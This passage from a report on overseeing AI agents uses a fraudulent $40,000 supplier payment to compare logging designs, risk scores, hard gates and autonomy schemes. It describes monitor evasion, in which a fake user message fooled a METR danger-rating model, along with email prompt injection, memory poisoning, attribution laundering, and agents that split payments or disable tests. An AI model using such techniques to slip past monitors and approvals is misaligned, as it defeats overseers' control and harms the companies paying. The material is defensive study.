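The accounts-payable company might similarly claim that its agent pays only accounts in the supplier file. One payment to another account would disprove this. To support the claim, the company needs a record that covers every payment and isn't written by the agent. Its bank statement meets both requirements. Accountants already match bank statements against the ledger, and matching them against the agent's traces as well would find payments that appear in the statements but not the traces, or the reverse. However, the bank statement can't show whether the trace includes every email the agent read or every note it wrote, and the company may have no independent record of those.

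### Alarms for missing entries

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, start from the problem that the agents under investigation produce the evidence about themselves. HANSARD, published in August 2026, is a proposed design for recording systems of several agents. It places recorders called witnesses at five points that an agent has to pass through in order to act:

- calling a model
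- calling a tool
- sending a message to another agent
- writing to memory
- delegating a task

The witnesses are separate programs, not agents, and keep their signing keys in a protected part of the computer. Each witness numbers its entries, links them in a hash chain, and continually publishes the latest hashes to an append-only log.

The numbering reveals some omissions. If the entries for tool calls jump from 211 to 213, HANSARD raises an alarm as soon as entry 213 arrives. It also raises an alarm when an agent saves something from an untrusted source to memory without a recorded check, such as when the accounts-payable agent copies a new account number into its notes. Depending on the company's preset rules, an alarm can hold an action until a person approves it or isolate the suspicious note.

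A gap in the numbers reveals only an entry that somebody removed after a witness numbered it. An action that bypasses all five points gets no number, so it leaves no gap. An attacker who controls a witness could also stop it from recording an action. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can rule this out within one organisation. They propose comparing its records with those of other organisations, such as the model provider. They describe an architecture, not a working system, and don't know whether a company could afford to run it at full scale.

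### From a record to blame

HANSARD also covers how an investigator should assign responsibility when several agents took part. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without a particular agent. HANSARD reruns the recorded task many times with that agent removed and calculates

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm without X)

This test fails when agents can replace each other. Suppose the company runs two identical treasury agents, A and B, and each will make a payment if the other doesn't. If A pays the fraudster, A appears harmless because B would have paid without it. An attacker could exploit this by spreading a harmful act over many interchangeable agents, a tactic that Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering.

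HANSARD therefore repeats the test while keeping some agents' actions the same as in the real run. B did nothing in that run, so the investigator keeps B inactive and removes A. Nobody pays in this test, which identifies A as a cause.

A second measure, the synergy residual, compares the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone:

ρ = (v(all) − sum of v(each)) / v(all)

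This table compares the two interchangeable agents with two agents in sequence, where the first must approve a payment before the second can make it:

| | Interchangeable agents | Agents in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing either one | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| ρ | 1 | −1 |
| Each agent's share of responsibility | ½ | ½ |

The last row uses the Shapley value, a standard method of dividing a joint result by averaging what each member adds over every possible order of joining. It gives the same answer in both cases, so HANSARD also reports ρ. A ρ near 1 means that no single agent was decisive. This can indicate laundering, but the spare copies of an agent that many companies run for reliability also produce a ρ near 1. Sardianos and colleagues have not yet tested the measure on real cases.

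They also limit what an investigator may claim from each level of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the trace | A hypothesis |
| E1 | One witness's record, checked for changes and gaps | A description of what the witness recorded |
| E2 | E1, plus reruns with agents removed | A claim about what caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent witnesses under separate control | A claim that names a responsible person or organisation |

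HANSARD's top tier traces the chain of delegation from the agents to the people and companies behind them. It examines who could have foreseen the harm and who could have intervened, but a court or regulator makes the final judgment.

The tier the company can reach depends on how it prepared before the incident. If it rents a model that the provider can change without notice, a rerun next month may not use the same model. Sardianos and colleagues would then not grant E2. The company could show that the agent read the email and then paid the account, but not that the email caused the payment. NeuroTaint's estimate of what the agent would have done without the email would probably not qualify for E2 either, because a language model produces it without rerunning the agent.

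### The agent's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace can include this text. For the $40,000 payment, it might read, "The supplier has new bank details, so I will update the account and pay the invoice." This would help an investigator because it points to the email. But the model under investigation wrote the reasoning, and it may leave out what influenced the decision.

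Sardianos and colleagues, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023), warn that models' stated reasons don't reliably match what determined their behaviour. HANSARD stores the reasoning but doesn't treat it as evidence of a cause. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI said that people's ability to detect misbehaviour by observing a model (monitorability) had fallen for GPT-6 Astra.

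An agent's written reasoning is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. If the agent writes that it will split a payment to stay under the limit, the company should stop the payment, but the company learns little from reasoning that looks innocent. Some models' reasoning is also hidden from customers, and no tracing format can recover it.

### Legal duties and the cost to privacy

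Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems that can log events automatically for as long as they are in use. Under Article 26(6), organisations that use such systems must keep the logs for at least six months. As Zhao notes, the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which already fall under EU product-safety law.

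Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers' invoices, so the accounts-payable agent probably falls outside these duties. Even for a high-risk system, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about what an agent did. Six months may also be too short. Sardianos and colleagues point out that intruders can remain undetected for longer than that, and lawsuits take longer still.

Storage probably won't limit how much the company can keep. If it traces 200 payments a day at a megabyte each, it collects about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Privacy is a harder problem, because full traces would contain suppliers' emails, bank details, a detailed record of Maria's working day, and anything else the agent read. Anyone who broke into the trace store would get all of it.

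OpenTelemetry gives developers three options for this content: don't record it, record it in the trace, or store it separately and put only a reference in the trace. It recommends separate storage for live systems that handle sensitive data. The operations team can then look for slow or failed tasks without being able to read the suppliers' emails. Defaults vary even within one platform, so companies should check what their own software does. Cloudflare documents two agent frameworks, one that stores no messages or tool results by default and one that stores all of them.

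Deleting personal data from a hash chain would normally break it. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and computing the chain from a hash of that content. After the retention period, it erases the encrypted content but keeps the hash, so the rest of the log can still be verified. However, a hash can reveal a short secret. If it covered only an eight-digit account number, anyone could try all 100 million possibilities within minutes. To prevent this, the number can be hashed together with a long random value, and both erased at the end of the period.

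HANSARD similarly lets a company keep hashes for years and the content for a shorter time. But once the company has deleted the supplier's email, the hash can only confirm whether a copy from elsewhere, such as the supplier's mail server, is the same message.

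## How should the different kinds of evidence be combined into one decision?

The evidence about the $40,000 payment conflicts. The token is valid, the agent is behaving normally and the trace is complete, but the account number came from a stranger's email. The payment system has to pay, hold or refuse, so the company needs a rule for combining the four kinds of evidence into one decision.

Rose and colleagues call such a rule a trust algorithm. In their zero-trust design, a component called the policy engine runs the algorithm, and a separate component in front of the payment system or database enforces the result. The algorithm's inputs are the request, what the organisation knows about the requester and its software, the requirements of the requested system, and reports of current attacks.

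A trust algorithm can use criteria or a score. With criteria, it grants a request only if every condition on a list holds. With a score, it weights each piece of evidence, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the total falls short, it can refuse the request or grant part of it, for example by letting the requester read a file but not change it.

The algorithm can also evaluate each request alone or take earlier ones into account. Rose and colleagues give the example of an employee in human resources who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. An algorithm that uses history can raise an alert, while one that ignores it grants every request because the employee is allowed to open each record.

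Rose and colleagues recommend using history where possible. The supplier email example supports this recommendation, because the 9:02 payment looks harmless without the 9:01 email. They also see advantages in combining history with a score, which adapts faster than rules that administrators must rewrite by hand. It is more doubtful whether a score should authorise an agent's payments.

### The case for a score

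A score is a good way to combine weak signals. Suppose one in 200 changes to a supplier's bank details is fraudulent, and there are three warning signs, an urgent tone, an unfamiliar contact and an email sent at an odd hour. Each sign is four times as common in fraudulent changes as in genuine ones. One sign raises the chance of fraud from 0.5% to about 2%, which hardly justifies stopping a payment. If the signs are independent, all three multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the chance to about 24%.

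Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so a weighted sum can do this calculation if the weights come from good data. Holding a payment whenever any sign appears would stop many genuine changes, but ignoring every weak sign would miss cases where several appear together.

A score also ranks cases, so if a clerk has time to check ten payments a day, the company can send the clerk the ten with the highest scores. Combining weak signals also improved Canale's results.

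### How KYA scores an agent

Designers have proposed scores for many parts of an agent system. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) even attaches a score to each item in an agent's memory. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a fuller example, an open-source tool called Know Your Agents (KYA). Quadri works at Veldt Labs, which develops the tool.

KYA gives each agent a risk score from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, based on how somebody has configured it. These are some of the points the accounts-payable agent might receive:

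| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 5 |
| Two tools that change records, at 4 points each | 8 |
| No human oversight | 30 |
| Write access | 6 |
| Financial data | 20 |
| Use in live systems | 15 |
| Total | 84 |

KYA labels scores up to 29 low, 30 to 59 medium, 60 to 84 high and 85 or more critical. A critical agent needs explicit approval. The accounts-payable agent's total is 84, one point short of critical, but KYA also multiplies the total for dangerous combinations, because risks can compound. The multiplier is 1.3 for an agent that changes records in live systems without oversight, which raises the score to 109, capped at 100. If a person approved every action, KYA would remove the 30 points for lack of oversight and would not apply this multiplier, so the score would be 54.

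This score describes the agent, so it is the same whether a payment goes to the supplier or to a stranger. It can be a reason to require approval for the agent's payments, but it can't help a clerk decide which ones to approve.

KYA adds up to 50 points for misbehaviour at run time, by default over the last 24 hours:

added points = min(50, sum of w × log₂(1 + c))

Here c is the number of incidents of one kind, such as attempts to use a forbidden tool, and w is the weight for that kind. The logarithm stops one repeated incident from dominating the score. Quadri says that one forbidden call and one data leak therefore score worse than ten forbidden calls. This is true only if a leak has at least roughly two and a half times the weight of a forbidden call. If both had a weight of 1, one call and one leak would add 2 points, while ten calls would add about 3.5.

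KYA also keeps a trust score for each user, agent and automated service. The score starts at 50, falls by 3 for a forbidden tool call and by 10 for a data leak, and recovers over time. KYA gives less weight to signals with more false positives. An agent enters the "blocked" band below 15, which from the starting score takes twelve forbidden calls or four leaks in quick succession. A single leak would therefore not put the agent in that band, even if it exposed every supplier's bank details.

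In addition to using scores, KYA requires every action to pass three separate checks, on the caller's role, the action and the tool. A good score can't override a failed check. The checks don't use the misbehaviour score, so that earlier incidents don't block later legitimate actions.

The weights come from expert judgement, governance literature and attack tests, and Quadri acknowledges that nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. KYA detected 89% of 1,200 test attacks, but that includes attacks it flagged and still allowed. A company that only reviews flags later would therefore stop fewer than 89% of these attacks.

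### What a good total can hide

Suppose the company rates each kind of evidence from 0 to 100 and pays when the average is at least 70. The supplier payment gets 100 for identity, 95 for behaviour, 90 for the trace and 0 for provenance. The average is 71, so the company pays the fraudster. The high scores for the valid token and normal behaviour have offset the zero for an account number that came from a stranger, although neither is evidence of whose account it is.

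A hard gate avoids this because it is a condition that must hold before an action proceeds, regardless of the other signals. If the company requires the account to be in the supplier file, this payment fails even with a better token or a longer record of good behaviour. A gate also gives a more useful reason for a refusal than a score of 71, because a clerk who reads "Account not in supplier file" knows what to check.

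In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) argues that only gates should authorise an agent's important actions. His main example of a score comes from a software vendor's introductory documentation. The score is a weighted sum of three risk signals, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system refuses an action if the score reaches 0.6.

Suppose the company uses these weights for three alarms, one for a new bank account (0.45), one for unusual behaviour (0.30) and one for suspicious text in an email (0.25). Each alarm is either on or off:

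| Alarms that are on | Score | Score rule | Three gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Pay | Pay |
| Text | 0.25 | Pay | Hold |
| Behaviour | 0.30 | Pay | Hold |
| New account | 0.45 | Pay | Hold |
| Behaviour and text | 0.55 | Pay | Hold |
| New account and text | 0.70 | Hold | Hold |
| New account and behaviour | 0.75 | Hold | Hold |
| All three | 1.00 | Hold | Hold |

Under the score rule, no single alarm can stop a payment, and neither can unusual behaviour combined with suspicious text. If the supplier email contains only a plain lie, the new account may be the only alarm, and the payment goes through.

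The vendor's own example uses probabilities, which makes the problem slightly worse. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38, which is below the thresholds for both quarantine and human review. Another guide from the same vendor tests each hazard separately, so Zabolotnii is criticising a common pattern that not every engineer follows.

### When a score and gates agree

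The problem in this example is the threshold. For yes-or-no signals, Zabolotnii proves that a weighted score makes the same decisions as gates exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. The proof assumes that the weights and threshold are positive, that both rules use the same alarms, and that each alarm sometimes goes off alone.

Suppose the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. If no alarm is on, the score is zero, which is below the threshold, so both rules allow the action. If any alarm is on, the score is at least that alarm's weight, which meets or exceeds the threshold, so both rules block the action.

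If the threshold is higher than one alarm's weight, the two rules disagree when only that alarm is on. The score equals that weight, so the score rule allows the action, but the gates refuse it.

The smallest weight in the table is 0.25, so with a threshold of 0.25 or lower, the two rules would match in every row. A score like this works as a set of gates, because alarms that are off cannot offset one that is on.

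The match between the weights and the threshold is easy to break by accident. If the weights add up to 1, the smallest of three can't be more than a third, and the smallest of ten can't be more than a tenth. A company that adds detectors and rescales the weights may have to lower the threshold each time. Otherwise, an alarm that used to stop payments on its own may no longer do so.

### A test on a coding agent

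Zabolotnii tested both rules on synthetic cases in which a coding agent proposes changes to files. He wrote 87 faulty changes and 87 similar harmless ones. The faults included writing outside the permitted folders, hiding a password in encoded text and switching off a test. The right response was to block 63 of the faulty changes and send the other 24 to a person.

| Rule | Should block, but allowed (63) | Should review, but allowed (24) | Harmless, but refused (87) |
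|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score with the published threshold | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score with a tuned threshold | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Simple permission check | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The published score rule caught seven faults, all of which set off two alarms with a combined weight of 0.70. The tuned rule, with a threshold of 0.05, made the same decision as the gates in every case. Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, and 30 matched the gates, all with thresholds of 0.25 or lower.

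The zeros for the gates are weaker evidence than they look, because Zabolotnii wrote both the gates and the cases. On the first run, the gates missed seven changes that needed review. He then improved the detector and ran the same cases again. In October 2026 he also corrected an earlier version of the study because most of its 280 reported cases were near copies of each other.

In a second test, Zabolotnii gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the written policy and a description of the gates, but not the software or the earlier cases, and asked it to write new cases. It wrote 79 faulty changes and 45 harmless ones. The gates allowed 35 of the faulty changes and refused one harmless change. The tuned score allowed the same 35 faulty changes, while the published score allowed 78.

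Zabolotnii then examined the 35 faults that had got through. Two had done so because the test software hadn't created a necessary file link, and the gates rejected them once the link existed. Eleven contained obviously fake passwords that the detector is designed to ignore, and six weakened tests in a way that the detector was never meant to catch. Excluding those last 17, the gates had missed 16 of 62 faults, or 26%. Seven of the 16 were real-looking passwords, some of them inside connection addresses or split across several lines.

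Neither rule helps with a fault that no detector catches. If the company has no check on where a bank account came from, neither gates nor a score will stop the $40,000 payment. The 26% comes from synthetic cases in one kind of work, so it is not an estimate of how often gates would miss fraud in accounts payable.

### Noisy signals

The proof doesn't cover signals that are uncertain, and gates can perform badly on these. Suppose the company has four detectors, each of which wrongly flags 5% of harmless payments, and their errors are independent. If every detector is a gate, the share of harmless payments that the company holds is

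1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

At 200 payments a day, that is 37 false holds. If the company waits for two alarms, it wrongly holds only 1.4% of payments, or about three a day, but it misses more fraud. If each detector catches 60% of fraudulent payments, again independently, acting on one alarm catches 97% of them and waiting for two catches 82%. Detectors that read the same email often fail together, so the real figures would probably be worse.

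The company therefore shouldn't turn every signal into a gate. Checking whether an account is in the supplier file makes a good gate because the software can look up a definite answer. How suspicious an email sounds is a matter of degree, so a detector's rating of it is better used as one part of a score.

Even a good score from a model shouldn't be grounds for releasing a payment, because an attacker may be able to influence the score. Zabolotnii cites a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In METR's system, a language model rated each of an agent's tool calls for danger, and any call that scored at least 3 out of 10 had to wait for a person. When testers added a fake user message to the text the rating model read, the average score for one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3, so no person would have seen the action.

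Zabolotnii's remedy is to let soft evidence reduce an agent's freedom but never override a failed gate. The company can send a payment to a clerk if the risk score is high, but it can't approve an account that isn't on file, even if the score is low. The threshold for sending payments to a clerk is then also a kind of gate, which the company can set according to how many payments its clerks have time to examine properly.

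Some false holds will remain, especially at first. Rose and colleagues expect a tuning phase in which badly configured rules deny legitimate requests. Staff will then want to loosen the rules. With a score, somebody might raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.30 to reduce holds, without realising that one alarm alone can no longer stop a payment. With gates, they would have to weaken a particular condition, which a reviewer is more likely to notice. KYA reduces this risk by letting customers make the default weights stricter but not more lenient.

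### Missing signals

Sometimes a check gives no answer, perhaps because the supplier file is offline. Many simple programs treat a missing value as zero, which in a risk score means safe. If the new-account detector in the earlier example stopped working, the other two alarms could add up to only 0.55. The score could then never reach 0.6, so the company would pay everything until somebody repaired the detector. An attacker could cause this failure deliberately by crashing the detector, without having to deceive it.

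KYA adds points when some kinds of information are missing. An agent with an unknown input source gets 10 points, while one with a declared connection to an outside service gets 8. Missing audits also raise the score. This discourages people from leaving fields blank, but strong evidence elsewhere can still keep the total below the limit.

In Zabolotnii's design, a gate can return pass, fail or unknown, and only a pass lets the action proceed. This makes the design "fail-closed", meaning that it stops the action when a check is unavailable. A company may leave out a gate that doesn't apply, but it must record why.

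When the software stops an action, it can sometimes fix the problem and try again, for example by refreshing out-of-date information or switching to a component approved for the task. Zabolotnii limits the number of attempts, after which the software must ask a person, wait or stop. If nobody qualified is available, it must not approve the action automatically.

Zabolotnii warns that failing closed can delay medical care or deny people a service, and he hasn't measured these harms in a real system. In accounts payable, it would usually mean a late payment, which is easier to fix than $40,000 in a stranger's account. But if the supplier file were offline for a week, the company would need a way to pay urgent invoices, for example by having two clerks check each account against a paper contract. It should decide this beforehand, because clerks under pressure may otherwise bypass the gates.

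### Approvals that no longer apply

A gate's result can become outdated while a payment is waiting. Suppose a clerk approves a payment to the account on file at 10:00, and the agent changes the account at 10:05. If the payment system checks only that an approval exists, the fraudulent payment goes through on the clerk's earlier approval. Zabolotnii therefore ties each approval to the exact action, the information behind it and the version of the rules. The approval lapses if any of these changes, and the software checks the gates again just before the action.

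Zabolotnii tried this on 18 short scripted sequences. The full rule gave the expected result in all 18. A version that looked only at the current state of the gates got 12 right, one that accepted old approvals after a change got 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16. He wrote both the sequences and the expected results, so the numbers illustrate what each feature is for but don't measure how often it helps.

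In another simulation, of 72 attempted actions in a code-merging workflow, a conventional system with the same features made exactly the same decisions as his. A company can therefore probably get the benefit by adding these features to its existing approval software.

### A decision table for supplier payments

For the accounts-payable agent, the company could use gates for identity, the bank account and the trace. Behaviour is a noisier signal, so it can be a reason to send a payment to a clerk but not to release one. The company can change how much the agent may do without approval, but these gates apply even after a long record of good payments.

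The payment system works down the table and follows the first row that applies. After a clerk deals with a held payment, the system starts again from the top. The $40,000 payment stops at the third row, but it could still reach the last row if a clerk had already entered the fraudster's account in the supplier file.

| Situation | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The token is invalid, or names the wrong agent | Identity | Refuse and alert the security team |
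| The authorization server, supplier file or trace recorder doesn't respond | Missing | Try again, then hold for a clerk |
| The bank account differs from the one in the supplier file | Provenance | Hold, and ring the supplier on the number already on file |
| The account or amount has changed since a clerk approved the payment | Trace | Cancel the approval and ask again |
| The agent's model, prompt or tools have changed, and there is no new baseline yet | Behaviour | Hold until a clerk approves this payment |
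| The agent's behaviour is unusual | Behaviour | Hold until a clerk has reviewed the task |
| None of the above | All four | Pay in the day's batch |

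## How much authority should an agent start with, and when should that change?

The last row of the decision table lets the accounts-payable agent pay an invoice without asking anyone. A new agent has no record to justify that, so the company needs a way to decide when the row should start to apply. Most published schemes treat the agent like a new employee, who starts with little authority, gains more as their record grows, and loses it when something goes wrong.

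### The Agentic Trust Framework

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a post from a cloud security industry body, describes an open specification that applies zero trust to agents. Its five elements are identity (who the agent is and who owns it), behaviour (logging and anomaly detection), data governance (what goes into the agent and what comes out), segmentation (limits on the systems, actions and amounts within the agent's reach) and incident response (stopping the agent).

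The framework then defines four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent may do | Main conditions for reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | None, as this is the starting level |
| Junior | Propose actions, and carry out those a person approves | Two weeks as an Intern, and a vulnerability assessment |
| Senior | Act alone within set limits, and notify people afterwards | Four weeks as a Junior, accuracy above 95%, and a penetration test |
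| Principal | Act alone within its area, and refer only unusual cases to people | Eight weeks as a Senior, accuracy above 99%, adversarial tests, and approval from a risk committee |

Each promotion also requires evidence of business value, a period with no critical incidents, and agreement from the agent's technical and business owners. An agent needs at least 14 weeks to rise from Intern to Principal. A Principal that causes a significant incident loses its level automatically.

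The order of the security tests does not suit accounts payable well. Adversarial tests, which would include prompt injection, become compulsory only for a Principal, but a Senior can already pay suppliers on its own after reading strangers' emails. The company should run those tests much earlier.

The accuracy figures are also less strict than they look. An agent that makes 200 payments a day with 99% accuracy gets about two wrong daily. For a Junior, the Cloud Security Alliance measures accuracy by how often people accept the agent's recommendations. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, warn that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. Suppose 8% of the agent's proposed payments are wrong and the clerk notices half of them. The clerk then accepts 96% of the payments, and the agent qualifies for promotion.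 Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks, which here would mean adding a few deliberately wrong payments to the clerk's queue to see whether the clerk stops them.

There is little evidence for the framework itself. The Cloud Security Alliance describes one unnamed healthcare IT team whose staff approved more than 95% of a Junior agent's recommendations without changes. That shows the process is workable, but not that its thresholds keep unsafe agents from gaining more authority.

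### A separate level for each action

A single level of authority for the whole agent is too coarse, because reading the ledger and changing a bank account carry very different risks. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running agents across a business, people assign levels to skills instead. A sales agent can assess new customers alone but may only draft contract terms for people to review. Legal commitments and large refunds need approval however well the agent performs on other tasks, and no agent can edit the file that records the levels.

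Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, go further and sort agents' actions into 33 classes by their consequences. They consider thirteen of these so severe that an agent can never earn the right to perform them unattended. Both work at Pheo, which develops the software they describe.

For the accounts-payable agent, the levels might look like this:

| Action | At the start | After a good record |
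|---|---|---|
| Read emails and look up invoices | Alone | Alone |
| Pay an account in the supplier file | A clerk approves each payment | Alone up to a limit, and a clerk checks a sample |
| Pay any other account | Hold until a clerk has rung the supplier | No change |
| Change a supplier's bank details in the file | Never | Never |

Only the second row changes, because a good record is no evidence about who owns a new bank account.

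### Tests before the first real payment

Before the agent gets even this much authority, the company can test it. Agents often publish a description of what they can do, called an agent card, which other agents use to decide what work to hand over. Nothing guarantees that the description is accurate. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (August 2026) presents AgentTrust, which compares the card with the tools the agent actually calls.

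AgentTrust reads the card and generates three kinds of test request. For an agent that looks up current weather, a request for the weather in Paris is within scope, and a request for a meeting tomorrow afternoon is outside it. A request for last winter's snowfall in Boston is a near miss, because it sounds like the agent's job but needs historical data. Red Hat found that violations cluster around near misses.

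A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well the agent kept to its scope. AgentTrust then checks the trace. If the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused, it loses half its score for that reply. If it called an undeclared tool even once in the test, its overall score falls to zero. This catches an agent that refuses a request after calling an undeclared tool, which nobody could detect from the reply alone.

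AgentTrust would probably pass the accounts-payable agent that lost the $40,000, because that agent used only its declared tools on a task within its scope. AgentTrust also sends each test as a single user message, whereas the fraud arrived in an email that the agent read partway through its work. Red Hat lists longer interactions and agents with dozens of tools as open problems.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, June 2026) proposes a fuller test. It starts from an "operational envelope", which states the agent's permitted actions, its subject area, the safety properties and regulations it must respect, and its level of autonomy. Software then generates test cases from a structured description of the industry's rules. For each rule, it creates at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where the agent should detect a violation.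 If a rule includes a number, such as a $10,000 reporting threshold, the software also creates cases just above and below it.

The test results go into a signed certificate. An agent that passes at least 95% of the cases is approved, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval, and one that scores lower can't be deployed. Tuan and Sanyal describe a bank's screening agent that handled 27 new customers correctly in a trial but missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list. The test gate flagged the cause, a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

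Tuan and Sanyal's pilot study is less encouraging. They generated 1,800 test cases and compared them with 125 legal requirements. Cases built from structured rules covered 48% of the requirements and cases built from invented user personas covered 33%, but Tuan and Sanyal want at least 95%. When they planted faults in agents, the four ways of generating tests caught between 40% and 57% of the faults at run time, and structured rules caught the fewest. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark. Tuan founded the company that makes the platform, and the same author wrote both the structured rules and the checklist for measuring coverage.

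A pass mark, like a weighted score, can hide a serious failure. An agent could pass 95% of the cases but fail every one about a changed bank account. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, avoids this for attacks by blocking the release if the agent makes even one unauthorised tool call in any adversarial test. AWS also starts every new agent at the lowest level of autonomy, whatever its test results. This is sensible because tests miss so many faults that passing them is a weak reason to let an agent pay people, even though failing one is a good reason to keep it out.

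### What a clean record proves

The remaining evidence is the agent's record in real work. Suppose the agent fails at a true rate p and its actions are independent of each other. The chance that n actions in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For an agent that makes 200 payments on each of 250 working days a year, the bound works out as follows:

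| Clean payments | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong payments this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | About 52 a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | About 12 a day |
| 300 | Just under 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | Just under 0.1% | 1 a week |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 a year |

Taneja and Weber use the first row to criticise a common rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals. They calculate that ten approvals provide 3 to 15 times less evidence than the operator's stated risk tolerance requires. AWS promotes an agent whose score stays high enough over 50 actions, which the accounts-payable agent could complete within an hour. Even if none of the 50 failed, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%. Ruling out a rate of more than one wrong payment a year would take three years without a wrong payment.

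The formula also assumes that past payments resemble future ones. During 3,000 payments, or three weeks, the company would expect three or four genuine changes of bank and probably no fraud. The record therefore shows that the agent handles routine invoices well, but gives almost no evidence of how it handles a fraudulent email. Collecting 300 genuine changes would take five years at 60 a year. Suppliers may also take weeks to complain about missing money, so the most recent month of payments shouldn't count yet.

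An attacker can also try more than once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that a record without failures is evidence about single attempts, while the risk in deployment comes from a campaign of them. If each fraudulent email has a 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent emails works.

The same clean record is also far less reassuring for an agent with a memory, because an attacker can keep partial progress. Suppose a fraud needs two steps, each with a 1% chance of success. If any failure sends the attacker back to the start, the fraud takes about 10,100 attempts on average. If the first success lasts, for example as a false account number in the agent's notes, it takes about 200.

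### When the record belongs to a different agent

When a company replaces the model behind an agent that has made 3,000 clean payments, the new model has made none of them. Editing the prompt or adding a tool creates the same problem, to varying degrees. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. The payment record is still valid because the payments were clean, but it no longer applies to the agent that will make the next payment, so the agent shouldn't automatically keep its authority.

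Evidence about an agent can stop applying even when nobody has changed the agent. In Shajari's example, a company has tested a trading agent under assumptions about how much prices move, and a market crash makes those assumptions false. The company might then lower the agent's trading limits or require approval for each trade. An accounts payable agent might face a similar change if its company bought a foreign competitor whose 400 suppliers write in another language and format account numbers differently.

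Tuan and Sanyal cancel the certificate whenever the code, the model or the structured rules change. This is safe, but it limits the record an agent can build. If the company edits the agent's prompt every Friday, each version makes at most 1,000 payments, and even a week without failures can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%. An agent that writes to its own memory changes with every task, so under the strictest reading it would never build up a record.

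Shajari proposes recording which pieces of evidence depend on which parts of the system and re-examining only those that a change affects. A new colour scheme in the email template would not affect the payment record, while a new model would affect nearly everything. This saves work only if somebody has mapped the dependencies correctly, which is hard when a small change of wording in a prompt can alter what the model does. A company that isn't sure should have a clerk approve payments again and restart the count from zero, which takes a day and a half of approvals for a bound of 1%.

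### Slow promotion and fast restriction

The schedules so far move in weeks, but an agent's condition can change within minutes. The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), which Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested in November, recalculates an agent's authority at regular intervals. It combines trust (T), stability (S) and risk (R), each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

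g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

Five boundaries, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide the scores into levels from 0 to 5. At each interval, TRAP follows the first of these rules that applies:

1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, lower the agent at once to the level its new score supports. If the agent is already at or below that level, leave it there.
2. If the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, add one to a counter. When the counter reaches three, raise the agent by one level and reset the counter.
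3. Otherwise, keep the level and reset the counter.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has a trust value of 0.70, a stability of 0.75 and a risk of 0.20. Its score is 0.35 + 0.225 − 0.04 = 0.535, which is level 3. To reach level 4, it would need three scores in a row of at least 0.70. If trust then falls to 0.40, stability falls to 0.60 and risk rises to 0.70, the new score is 0.20 + 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.24, which is level 1. If this drop of 0.295 happens in one step, TRAP lowers the agent to level 1 immediately.

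But if the same decline takes five equal steps, each one is only 0.059, and the first rule never applies. The table compares TRAP with a symmetric rule, which lowers an agent by one level after three scores in a row that are more than 0.05 below the bottom of its current level:

| Interval | Score | Level the score supports | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.535 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
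| 1 | 0.476 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.358 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.299 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If the score then stays at 0.24, the symmetric rule reaches level 1 two intervals later. TRAP leaves the agent at level 3 indefinitely.

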